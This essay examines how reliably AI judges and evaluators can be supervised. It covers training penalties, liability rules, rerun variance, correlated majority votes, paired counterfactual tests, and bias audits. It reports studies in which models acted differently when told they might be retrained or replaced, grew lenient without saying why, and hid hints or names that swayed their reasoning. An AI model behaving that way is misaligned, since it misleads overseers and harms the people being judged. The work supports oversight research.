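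Telling an AI judge what its job is may help more than threatening it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models judged court cases in which counsel had presented a planted error. The judges pointed out and rejected the error in 25% of rulings when the instructions stated their duty, up from 9% when they did not. Claude Opus 5 rose from 53% to 84%, while two of the models did not change. Stating the duty did not affect how often the error got into the ruling, but that was already rare (2.9% of 3,832 rulings). A judge that openly corrects an error is still easier to supervise than one that silently ignores it, because a reader can see that it noticed.

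### How a penalty in training differs from a threat

Developers penalize models all the time during training, and these penalties do work. In reinforcement learning the model gives many verdicts, a reward function scores each one, and an algorithm changes the weights to make well-rewarded verdicts likelier. In its simplest form, the change after one verdict is proportional to

(R − b) · ∇ log P(verdict | case).

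Here R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, P is the probability that the model gives this verdict on this case, and ∇ marks the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. If the reward is below the baseline, the first factor is negative and the weights move the other way, so the model becomes less likely to repeat the verdict.

A threat gives a human examiner a reason to be honest but doesn't change his character, so he may lie again once the checks stop. A penalty in training changes the disposition behind a model's later verdicts, even if the model doesn't know about the penalty, fear it or remember it. The change persists without further penalties, at least until someone trains the model again. Lemley and Casey similarly wrote that legal penalties can deter a robot only if someone encodes their cost in its algorithm.

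This lets training reduce even honest errors, which a threat barely affects. But a threat also covers unchecked cases, and training covers them only if the model applies what it learned to cases outside its training. Training also makes false approvals of the kind the checker misses more likely, because they earn the same reward as sound ones.

Becker's method of pairing rare checks with large penalties also works badly here. A penalty of 3,000 on 5% of false approvals has the same average as a penalty of 150 on all of them. But the rare penalty has a standard deviation of about 650 across false approvals, more than four times its average, so the algorithm needs many more examples to find the right direction in which to adjust the model. Developers have little reason to use rare penalties, because they can train on cases whose correct verdicts they already know and check every one.

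Work cited by Gupta and colleagues found that some models behaved differently when they had information suggesting that their developers would retrain or replace them, so the prospect of retraining can itself act as a threat.

### Fines and audits for developers

Even if a fine has no effect on a model, it may influence the people who can change it. Kolt would assign liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. American agency law makes a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent, and he suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule would cover an operator who bought an unsuitable AI evaluator or kept using it after complaints.

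Some liability rules can reward the wrong behavior. Oliver warns that if responsibility depends on how much control a company exercises, companies can escape it by exercising less. Kolt sees another risk in holding specialized systems to a higher standard than general ones. Large developers might then avoid building, say, a dedicated model for marking exams, and leave the job to smaller companies that do it worse.

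Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A fine that large gives a company reason to comply, but the duties it enforces concern such things as technical documentation, model evaluation and the handling of systemic risks. A model's wrong verdict on a grant application is not in itself a breach. Illinois SB 315 relies on audits, which can likewise examine how a company tests its models without examining many of the models' verdicts.

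Some AI evaluators fall under the Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses, since the listed areas include the administration of justice and access to education. Others, such as a model that grades other models' output, may not. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the EU has postponed these high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also argue that the Act relies heavily on standards that industry helps to write, and that regulators lack the expertise and money to supervise autonomous systems well.

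Pressure on a developer affects verdicts less directly than pressure on a human examiner, who can decide to be honest about the case in front of him. A developer whose model gives a million verdicts a year decides none of them and can only change the model, its instructions or the uses it permits. Such a change may alter every later verdict at once, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Documentation and testing improve verdicts only if they lead to such a change.

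There is some reason to doubt that regulators can rely on paperwork alone. Okamoto and colleagues found that overall compliance in their basic tests ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, and that neither standard benchmark scores nor developers' own accounts of their training predicted a model's rate. A regulator who read only those documents would have learned little about which purchasing assistant obeys the law. A company that is liable for its assistant's purchases has a reason to select among models by testing several on its own cases and keeping the best.

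No experiment like the one in Gujarat seems to have compared the verdicts of models whose developers face fines or audits with those of models whose developers do not. A regulator could adapt the back-checks to AI evaluators by having independent experts re-judge a random sample of the cases and basing the operator's or developer's fine on the evaluator's error rate.

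## Asking the same AI judge many times

An operator can rerun an AI judge on every case because doing so takes only computing time, whereas having independent experts re-judge verdicts is slow and expensive. How much rerunning helps depends on how much of the judge's error varies between runs.

### Why the same input can produce different verdicts

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

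P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose a judge's score for "pass" is 1 higher than its score for "fail" and every other token has negligible probability. The judge answers "pass" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%, so at temperature 0 the software picks that token.

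*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports how temperature affected a judge that scored 30 answers five times each. The standard deviation between runs averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average of the five scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures, so averaging mostly canceled out the extra randomness.

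Operators don't always know which temperature they are using. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI safety institute. The tool called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider silently applied its default of 1. Some borderline items switched between pass and fail when Tamba repeated the evaluation.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness, but verdicts can still change because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4 and ends at 1,000. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Graphics chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

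The order changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The chip divides up its sums according to batch size, so the same request can produce slightly different scores on a busy server and a quiet one (*LLM-42*, 2026). Rounding alone would not cause this, because the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the batch a request lands in varies (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which considers varying server load the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent answers.

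These differences are tiny and usually harmless. But when the top two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can swap their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. If the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, one changed word near the beginning may change the rest of the argument.

Tamba found that one or two of seven borderline items still changed at temperature 0, where the judge always picks its top token. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting. An operator who runs the model on its own servers has a better option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that performs the sums in the same order whatever the batch size, which removes the variation that batch size causes.

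### How often verdicts change

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and could prefer either answer or call a tie. The flip rate, which is the share of runs on a question that differ from the judge's most common verdict, averaged 13.6%.

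The average combines two quite different groups of questions. The judges' mean flip rate was 2.9% on 14 of them and 23.6% on the other 15. Two single runs also disagree with each other more often than one run disagrees with the majority. Yagubyan's counts for each question imply that two runs would disagree about 18% of the time.

Yagubyan also calculated how many runs an operator would need for a stable verdict. The majority of three runs matched the 50-run majority about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. On the 15 unstable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 runs did not reach 95%. We would expect this from near ties. If a judge prefers one answer on 54% of runs, the majority needs roughly 420 runs to have a 95% chance of reflecting that preference, and such a slight preference is probably not worth finding.

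These calculations compare each verdict with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. Yagubyan describes verdicts that differ from the majority as incorrect and estimates that a test of 100 questions contains about 14 of them. The data support only the claim that about 14 verdicts differ from the judge's usual verdict. The study also used pairs of answers of similar quality, which are harder to tell apart than most, and randomly varied the order of the two answers. Some flips may therefore come from a preference for whichever answer appears first, a fault that perfectly repeatable judges can also have.

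At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found much more variation in the larger GPT-4.1, also at temperature 0 and with the version fixed. The judge compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders. Its verdict (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the questions between two identical runs.

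The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly canceled out. Between two of the runs, 56 questions moved in favor of one model and 49 in favor of the other. This variation is probably acceptable when the judge is only used to find out which of two models is better, but it isn't acceptable when an organization uses the judge to approve individual applications, because a stable average doesn't help the applicants whose verdicts changed.

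The judge's instructions affect how often its verdicts change between runs. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, 2% to 7% of outcomes changed, depending on the other instructions. One likely reason is that a single word leaves less room for variation than a page of argument. But with Yorke's simplest instructions of this kind, the judge also called ties on 43.5% of questions, up from 18.5%, and Yorke did not establish which set of verdicts was more accurate. An operator who chooses instructions only for repeatability may get a judge that is more consistent only because it is less discriminating.

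How often verdicts change on repeated runs varies even more between judges than between instructions. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10% across the benchmarks. All the judges ran on one cloud platform, so the difference could partly reflect how the platform serves each model. An operator therefore has to measure how often its own judge's verdicts change on the service it uses.

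### One answer repeated forever

Fixing the software so that the same input always produces the same output removes the variation between runs, but the output may still be a matter of chance. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) calls this "fixed randomness". A model that could have answered either way gives the operator the same answer every time, and if that answer is wrong, the error recurs on every run.

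Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested this in *Rating Roulette*. They had three openly available models judge whether machine-written summaries agreed with the articles they summarized, and compared the verdicts with human labels. They ran each judge three times with normal sampling and took the majority verdict, then ran it with sampling turned off. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

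| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Taking the majority of three runs gained 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling harms accuracy, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the usual differences between single runs. A safer reading is that the answer given without sampling is about as good as that of any single run, so an operator who turns off sampling gets repeatable answers but not the gain from voting.

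That gain is useful but small. Llama 3.1's repeated judgments agreed poorly, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. With some of this inconsistency removed, the model was still wrong on nearly four summaries in ten, so most of its error must have another source.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose an AI judge scores essays out of 100. Its score for essay i on run j can be written as

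score = t_i + b + s_i + e_ij.

Here t_i is the score the essay deserves. The severity b is the judge's constant tendency to score too high or too low. The stable error s_i is specific to the essay and repeats on every run, for instance because the judge marks down an unusual but valid argument. The run noise e_ij changes from run to run. Let s_i and e_ij average zero and be unrelated to each other, and let the noise be independent across runs.

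If the operator averages n runs, b and s_i stay exactly as they were, while the variance of the noise falls to 1/n of its original size. Squaring the error and taking its average over many essays gives

mean squared error = b² + σ_s² + σ_e² / n,

where σ_s and σ_e are the standard deviations of the stable error and the run noise. The products of different errors drop out because they average zero.

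Suppose an AI judge has a severity of 6 points, a stable error with a standard deviation of 8, and run noise with a standard deviation of 10. This example is rather favorable to resampling because the run noise is the largest of the three.

| Runs averaged | Severity² + stable variance | Run-noise variance | Typical error (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 11.5 |
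| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Ten runs reduce the typical error from 14.1 points to 10.5, and most of that improvement comes from the first three. No number of runs reduces it below 10. An operator with trusted scores for some essays could estimate the judge's severity and subtract it, which would lower the limit to 8 but leave the stable errors on individual essays.

Reruns also cannot show how high this limit is. The operator can estimate the run noise, about 10 points, from the spread between runs without knowing what score any essay deserves. But the stable errors of 6 and 8 points don't affect that spread, because they are the same in every run, so a judge with a large stable error can look as consistent as a judge with none.

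Yagubyan had AI judges score each answer on its own 50 times and found that 44.7% of the variance was between repeated scores of the same answer. The paper treats the other 55.3% as genuine differences in quality, but that share also includes stable error, because a judge that consistently overrates confident prose would produce stable differences between answers too. The study's data can't be used to work out how much of the 55.3% is quality and how much is error.

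### Majority votes when runs share their mistakes

Many evaluators give a verdict, such as pass or fail, instead of a score. An old theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet is the usual argument for taking a majority. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, a larger jury is more likely to be right. For three voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

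3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.70, this comes to 0.784, a gain of more than eight points.

Repeated runs of one judge do not meet the condition of independence. A judge that is right 70% of the time overall may be right on nearly every run for easy cases and wrong on nearly every run for others. Voting barely helps in either group. In cases where the judge is right on only 30% of runs, voting lowers accuracy to 22% with three runs and 8% with eleven.

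Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a model that takes this into account. Let q be the probability that the judge is right on a particular case. Instead of giving every case the same q, they let it vary between cases according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its two parameters come from the judge's overall accuracy p and the correlation ρ between its errors on different runs:

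s = 1/ρ − 1, α = p·s, β = (1 − p)·s.

The parameter ρ is the share of the variance in correctness that lies between cases. When it is 0, every case has the same q and the votes are independent, and when it is 1, the judge is always right on some cases and always wrong on the rest. It plays the same role as the stable component of the essay scores.

Suppose p = 0.70 and ρ = 0.7. Then s is about 0.429, α is 0.300 and β is about 0.129. To find the accuracy of a three-run majority, average 3q² − 2q³ over all cases. For a beta distribution, the average of q² is

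α(α + 1) / [s(s + 1)] = 0.637,

and the average of q³ is

α(α + 1)(α + 2) / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)] = 0.603.

The majority is therefore right with probability 3 × 0.637 − 2 × 0.603, which is 0.704 when calculated from the unrounded values. The two extra runs add less than half a percentage point, whereas independent votes would add 8.4 points. Even with unlimited runs, accuracy in this model would reach only about 0.708.

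Agreement between the runs can also make an operator far too confident in the verdict. In the same example, all three runs agree on 81% of cases, and about a quarter of those verdicts are wrong. If the votes were independent, only 7% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

The correlations Yang and colleagues measured suggest this example is fairly realistic. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, repeated runs of Qwen3 models had correlations between 0.944 and 0.972, and repeated runs of MiniMax models had correlations between 0.664 and 0.706. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

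The researchers compared their formula with one that assumed independence. The independent version missed the juries' observed accuracy by a median of 0.078 on LLMBar and 0.093 on PandaLM, another set of comparisons. Their own formula, which included the measured correlation, missed by 0.008 and 0.004. This is strong evidence against independence but weaker evidence for the beta distribution. The researchers estimated ρ from the same votes whose outcome they predicted, and at such high correlations, assuming that voting changes nothing would have been nearly as accurate.

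Haldar and Hockenmaier's results fit the same pattern. A majority vote over three runs raised Qwen 3's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%. It would have risen to about 89% if the model had been equally accurate on both kinds of summary and its runs had been independent.

Yang and colleagues found that juries mixing different models also did worse than independent votes would have done. Models from different companies may learn from similar text, and in this experiment they also received the same instructions, which could lead them to make the same mistakes.

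### Using disagreement between runs

Repeated runs are often more useful for finding doubtful cases than for correcting them. Yorke sorted questions by how strongly the judge had preferred one answer in a separate run. Of the questions where it had no preference, 43.4% changed outcome when the judge ran again, compared with about 5% of those where its preference was strongest. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) suggests that such changes are not necessarily a defect, because the judge may rate the two answers about equally and still have to choose one.

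An operator could run every case three times and send those with differing verdicts to a person. This has an advantage over the back-checks in Gujarat, which covered only a sample of cases. But it will miss any mistake that the judge repeats in all three runs, so a person should also check some of the cases where all three verdicts were the same.

Resampling may not be necessary to find a judge's unstable verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a judge that gives the probability that an answer meets a requirement. Over five passes, its verdict changed only where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. With such a judge, an operator could find most of the unstable verdicts from the probabilities in a single run.

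The operator can also change the voting rule. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports on judges that decided whether 200 proofs were acceptable. For two judges that were too lenient, accepting a proof only if all three runs passed it raised agreement with the reference verdicts from 0.851 to 0.888 and from 0.810 to 0.849. A third judge, which was not lenient, did not improve on its best single run.

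Requiring unanimity helped because it made the lenient judges stricter. Each proof had three chances to fail, so fewer passed by luck. The same rule also rejects more sound proofs, so it is a poor choice if the judge is already balanced or the organization cares most about wrongful rejections. The operator can't tell which rule suits a judge from reruns alone, and needs some correct verdicts to compare against the judge's.

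### Two committees for the same paper

Human evaluators are inconsistent too, but this is hard to measure by asking the same person twice, because people remember their earlier verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks don't record how consistently each human rater judges the same item. Organizations can, however, give the same case to different people.

In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 organizers randomly selected 10% of submissions and gave each to two separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. Their decisions differed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same average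 rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%.

The disagreement looks worse to an accepted author. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Some of these were close calls, and disagreement falls to 16.0% after allowing for papers that the committees had marked as borderline. But on 24 papers, one committee was unanimous for acceptance and the other was unanimous for rejection.

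The 2014 experiment was smaller, with 166 papers and 43 disagreements. Its organizers, Cortes and Lawrence, later divided the variance in the conference's review scores into three parts, much like the essay scores above (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The parts were 1.28 for quality on which reviewers agreed, 0.24 for differences in reviewers' severity, and 1.27 for each reviewer's particular opinion of the paper.

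Committees and reruns differ on that last point. A reviewer who dislikes a paper for its method would probably dislike it again tomorrow, even without remembering the first reading. Asking him ten times would mostly repeat one opinion instead of averaging ten, as a committee does. In the essay example, averaging ten runs of one judge leaves a typical error of 10.5 points. Averaging ten different judges would leave about 4.5 points if each had errors of the same size and all the errors, including severity, were independent and averaged zero.

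Real reviewers may fall short of this ideal. Cortes and Lawrence simulated committees of three reviewers who differed only as much as their figures implied, and found that the second committee should accept about 63% of the papers accepted by the first. The actual figure was about 50%, which they considered within the margin of error for such a small experiment. A larger experiment in 2021 produced nearly the same figure, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the gap. Reviewers of the same paper may share some errors, but the gap may also arise because the simulation left out the discussions that lead to a final decision.

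Even perfect agreement between committees would not show that they had chosen the best papers. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept papers by their number of references, and so agree on the wrong papers. They add that some variation in mistakes may be desirable, because it prevents reviewers from always rejecting the same kind of paper. An author whom one committee treats unfairly can submit the paper elsewhere and get new reviewers, but an applicant harmed by an AI judge's stable error will probably get the same verdict from every organization that uses the same model with similar instructions.

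## Changing one feature of the input and asking again

An operator who suspects what causes a stable error in an AI judge can look for it with a counterfactual query, whereas rerunning the judge on the same input cannot reveal it. If a judge of grant applications seems to favor well-known universities, the operator can swap in the name of a little-known one and compare the verdicts. As with witnesses questioned separately, the judge can't adjust one answer to fit the other, because it has no access to the first version when it reads the second.

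### How a paired test works

A single run of each version proves little about one application, because the verdict might have changed between two runs of the same version. Suppose the operator runs each version 20 times, and the judge approves the application 18 times with the well-known name and 9 times with the other. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about six times in a thousand, so the name very probably affected the judge's verdicts on this application.

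To find out whether the judge favors well-known universities in general, the operator needs many applications but fewer runs of each. Suppose it has 1,000 applications and runs the judge once on each version of each application. It also runs the judge a second time on the version that names the well-known university, to see how many verdicts change when the application stays the same.

| Comparison | Approved only the first time | Approved only the second time | Verdicts that differ |
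|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known name, then little-known name | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Well-known name, then the same name again | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The well-known name won approval in 90 of the 140 split pairs and lost it in 50, so it raised the approval rate by 4 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired verdicts, shows whether chance could explain this. With b and c as the two counts, it computes

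(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 39² / 140 = 10.9.

If the name had no effect, a value this high would occur only about once in a thousand tests.

The second row shows that about 100 verdicts change even when the name stays the same, so the simplest reading is that the name caused about 40 of the 140 changes, all in the same direction. Without that row, the operator might attribute all 140 to the name.

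The method works for scores too. Take the essays that an AI judge scores out of 100, and let d_i be the effect that changing the feature has on the score of essay i. If the operator averages n runs of each version and subtracts one average from the other, the result is

d_i + noise, where the noise has variance 2σ_e² / n.

The deserved score, the severity and the rest of the stable error are the same in both versions, so they cancel out. The operator can therefore measure part of the judge's stable error without knowing what any essay deserves. With run noise of 10 points, ten runs of each version give d_i a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a 5-point effect on one essay would be hard to detect. Over 1,000 essays with one run of each version, the average effect has a standard error of about 0.45 points, provided the feature affects all the essays similarly.

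### Swapping the order of two answers

The order in which a judge sees two answers should not affect which one it prefers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested this by swapping the order and leaving the wording unchanged. The study covered 21 judges from nine companies and collected about 541,000 judgments in total. It measured position bias on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons with verdicts from human experts. Each answer appeared once in first place and once in second, so an unbiased judge would choose whichever answer came first half the time. Position bias is the difference between one half and the proportion of times the judge chose the answer in first place. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

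The researchers also ran 16 of the judges repeatedly on identical inputs. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but also the strongest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

Repeating a query doesn't reveal a judge's bias toward the first answer, because every run presents the answers in the same order. A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time, which would look like a firm opinion about the answers. The operator could tell the difference only by swapping their order.

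The bias figures need some caution. If every verdict named a winner, Llama 3.3 70B's bias of 0.057 would mean that swapping the answers changed at least 11.4% of its verdicts, but Norman and colleagues report 7.7%. Ties may explain the mismatch, because a judge that often calls ties will choose the first answer less than half the time even if it favors neither position, and the formula may count this as bias. The researchers also set the temperature to 0 and switched off the models' reasoning, so the models may behave differently in ordinary use.

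Counting changed verdicts is more direct. Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in LLMBar, the comparisons designed to mislead judges. The swap changed 32.0% of verdicts by the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.7% of those by MiniMax-M2.7, which is much more accurate. Some of those verdicts would have changed on an identical rerun, but probably not many, because the temperature was only 0.1.

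The effect also depends on the cases. GPT-4o-mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench, a harder set that includes mathematics and coding. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed fewer on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. An operator therefore learns little about its own judge from a published bias figure and would learn more by swapping the answers in its own cases.

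Research on length bias shows why changing a feature is better than looking for a correlation. Norman and colleagues correlated judges' verdicts with the answers' difference in length and found almost no relationship, never above 0.011. Yang and colleagues instead added harmless filler to answers and measured a length bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The judges and cases differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But a correlation can miss a preference for length if the longer answers in the set happen to be worse, while filler lengthens an answer without improving it.

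### Software for testing judges

Testing many features requires many altered inputs. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organization RAND that produces them. A language model makes one change to each answer, such as adding blank lines, changing the wording or explaining more, and a second model checks the result. A person can then accept, correct or reject the altered answer before the judge scores it. The software also submits identical copies, so that the effect of a change can be compared with run noise.

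Dev and colleagues tested four judges this way. For three of their collections, they usually altered ten answers per test. PERSUADE contains school essays, which the judges scored from 1 to 6, while HarmBench and FORTRESS contain answers to dangerous requests. The table shows the share of scores that matched the expected score, averaged over the judges.

| Change to the answer | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
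|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (three kinds of change) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Different wording | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout reduce reliability more than changes in wording. The HarmBench figures fit this, but the reverse was true on FORTRESS. On PERSUADE the judges seldom gave the expected score even on identical copies, and they did no better on those than on most of the altered essays, so the alterations can't explain their low reliability there. The software compares each score with a reference, so a judge can fail by making the same mistake on both versions. To measure the effect of the change alone, an operator should compare the judge's score on the altered answer with its own score on the original.

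A judge that approved everything would pass any test of whether irrelevant changes sway it. The RAND software therefore also rewrites some answers so that the correct verdict changes. On FORTRESS, the four judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time on average. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when an edit should not matter, but only 0.319 for changing them when it should. They detected edits that broadened a claim but missed most edits that made a claim more definite. An operator who tests only irrelevant changes may choose the judge that responds least to relevant ones.

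### Fictitious résumés

Economists have long tested human employers in a similar way. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, which also found a gap in favor of White names.

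These experiments estimate average bias across many decisions. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, and a recruiter who called only one of two similar applicants might have done so by chance. With roughly 770 applications per company, Kline and colleagues could also learn something about individual companies, but their results cannot show whether a particular rejected applicant would have received a call under another name. The operator of an AI evaluator can change the name on the rejected application and run it again.

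Gao and colleagues applied the résumé method to 14 language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level job postings. The two profiles in each pair differed only in the candidate's name. Each model read one profile at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

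None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

The average gap can also be small when many individual verdicts change. GPT-oss-120b showed almost no net preference, with a gap of 0.16 points, but it gave different verdicts in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7% of them. It accepted few candidates overall, and the published acceptance rate implies that in more than 40% of the cases where it accepted a candidate, it rejected the same profile under the other name. Either names influenced it in both directions or many of its verdicts would have changed on an identical rerun. The researchers assumed without testing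 that a temperature of 0 made the verdicts repeatable, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. Running some profiles twice unchanged would have done so.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take the first explanation seriously. The study analyzed nearly a million résumé summaries in which four models described candidates under different names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism varied slightly with the name, mostly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulated hiring process, these differences made decisions unstable in both directions, which an audit that looks only for an average gap might not detect.

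### Testing the reasons a model gives

Changing the input can also show whether a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that an expert favored a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

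Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models, some of them newer, on 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by the kind of hint. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but 35.5% when the model was told it had chosen that answer before.

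This is weak evidence that newer models are more open about what influences them. Young's hints were more explicit, and DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in his and 39% in the earlier one. The rate also depends on how acknowledgments are counted, since a second classifier put the overall rate in the same cases at 82.6%. And because Young ran each question only once without a hint, some of the switches may have been random variation between runs. A model that switched by chance would have no influence to acknowledge, but the study would still count it as failing to acknowledge the hint.

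An operator's chances of noticing the influence also depend on which text it can read. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. An organization that stores only a judge's final explanation may therefore discard the reasoning that mentions the influence.

In hiring, even a model's reasoning may not show what changed its decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning never mentioned either as a factor. Gupta and colleagues similarly reported that judges became more lenient without mentioning the consequences described in their instructions. It is easy to find a respectable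 reason for or against almost any résumé, whereas a hint about an exam answer is conspicuous.

Planted hints are somewhat artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same problem in ordinary questions, including cases where a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. Reasoning models did better than others but still sometimes gave misleading explanations. An operator can therefore use a judge's stated reasons to decide what to test, but should rely on the altered inputs for the answer.

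### Features nobody thought to test

A paired test can detect a feature's influence only if somebody thought to change that feature. An operator might test race and gender but never think to test Spanish. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for features to test. Its software shows a language model about 30 sample applications and asks which features might affect a decision. It then writes versions with and without each feature, runs the model under test on both, applies McNemar's test, and checks whether the model's reasoning cited the feature.

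The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The software found that some models responded to race and gender, as well as to features such as a candidate's Spanish proficiency and the formality of the writing. Adding a sentence saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the sentence changed the decision, the model's reasoning mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time.

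Some of these findings may not hold up, since a third of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The method also relies on a model, rather than the examiner, to propose which features to test. If that model shares the judge's blind spots, neither will reveal them, and a list of 50 plausible features can still omit the one that matters. A long list also makes each feature harder to confirm, because testing more features requires stronger evidence for each one. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features.

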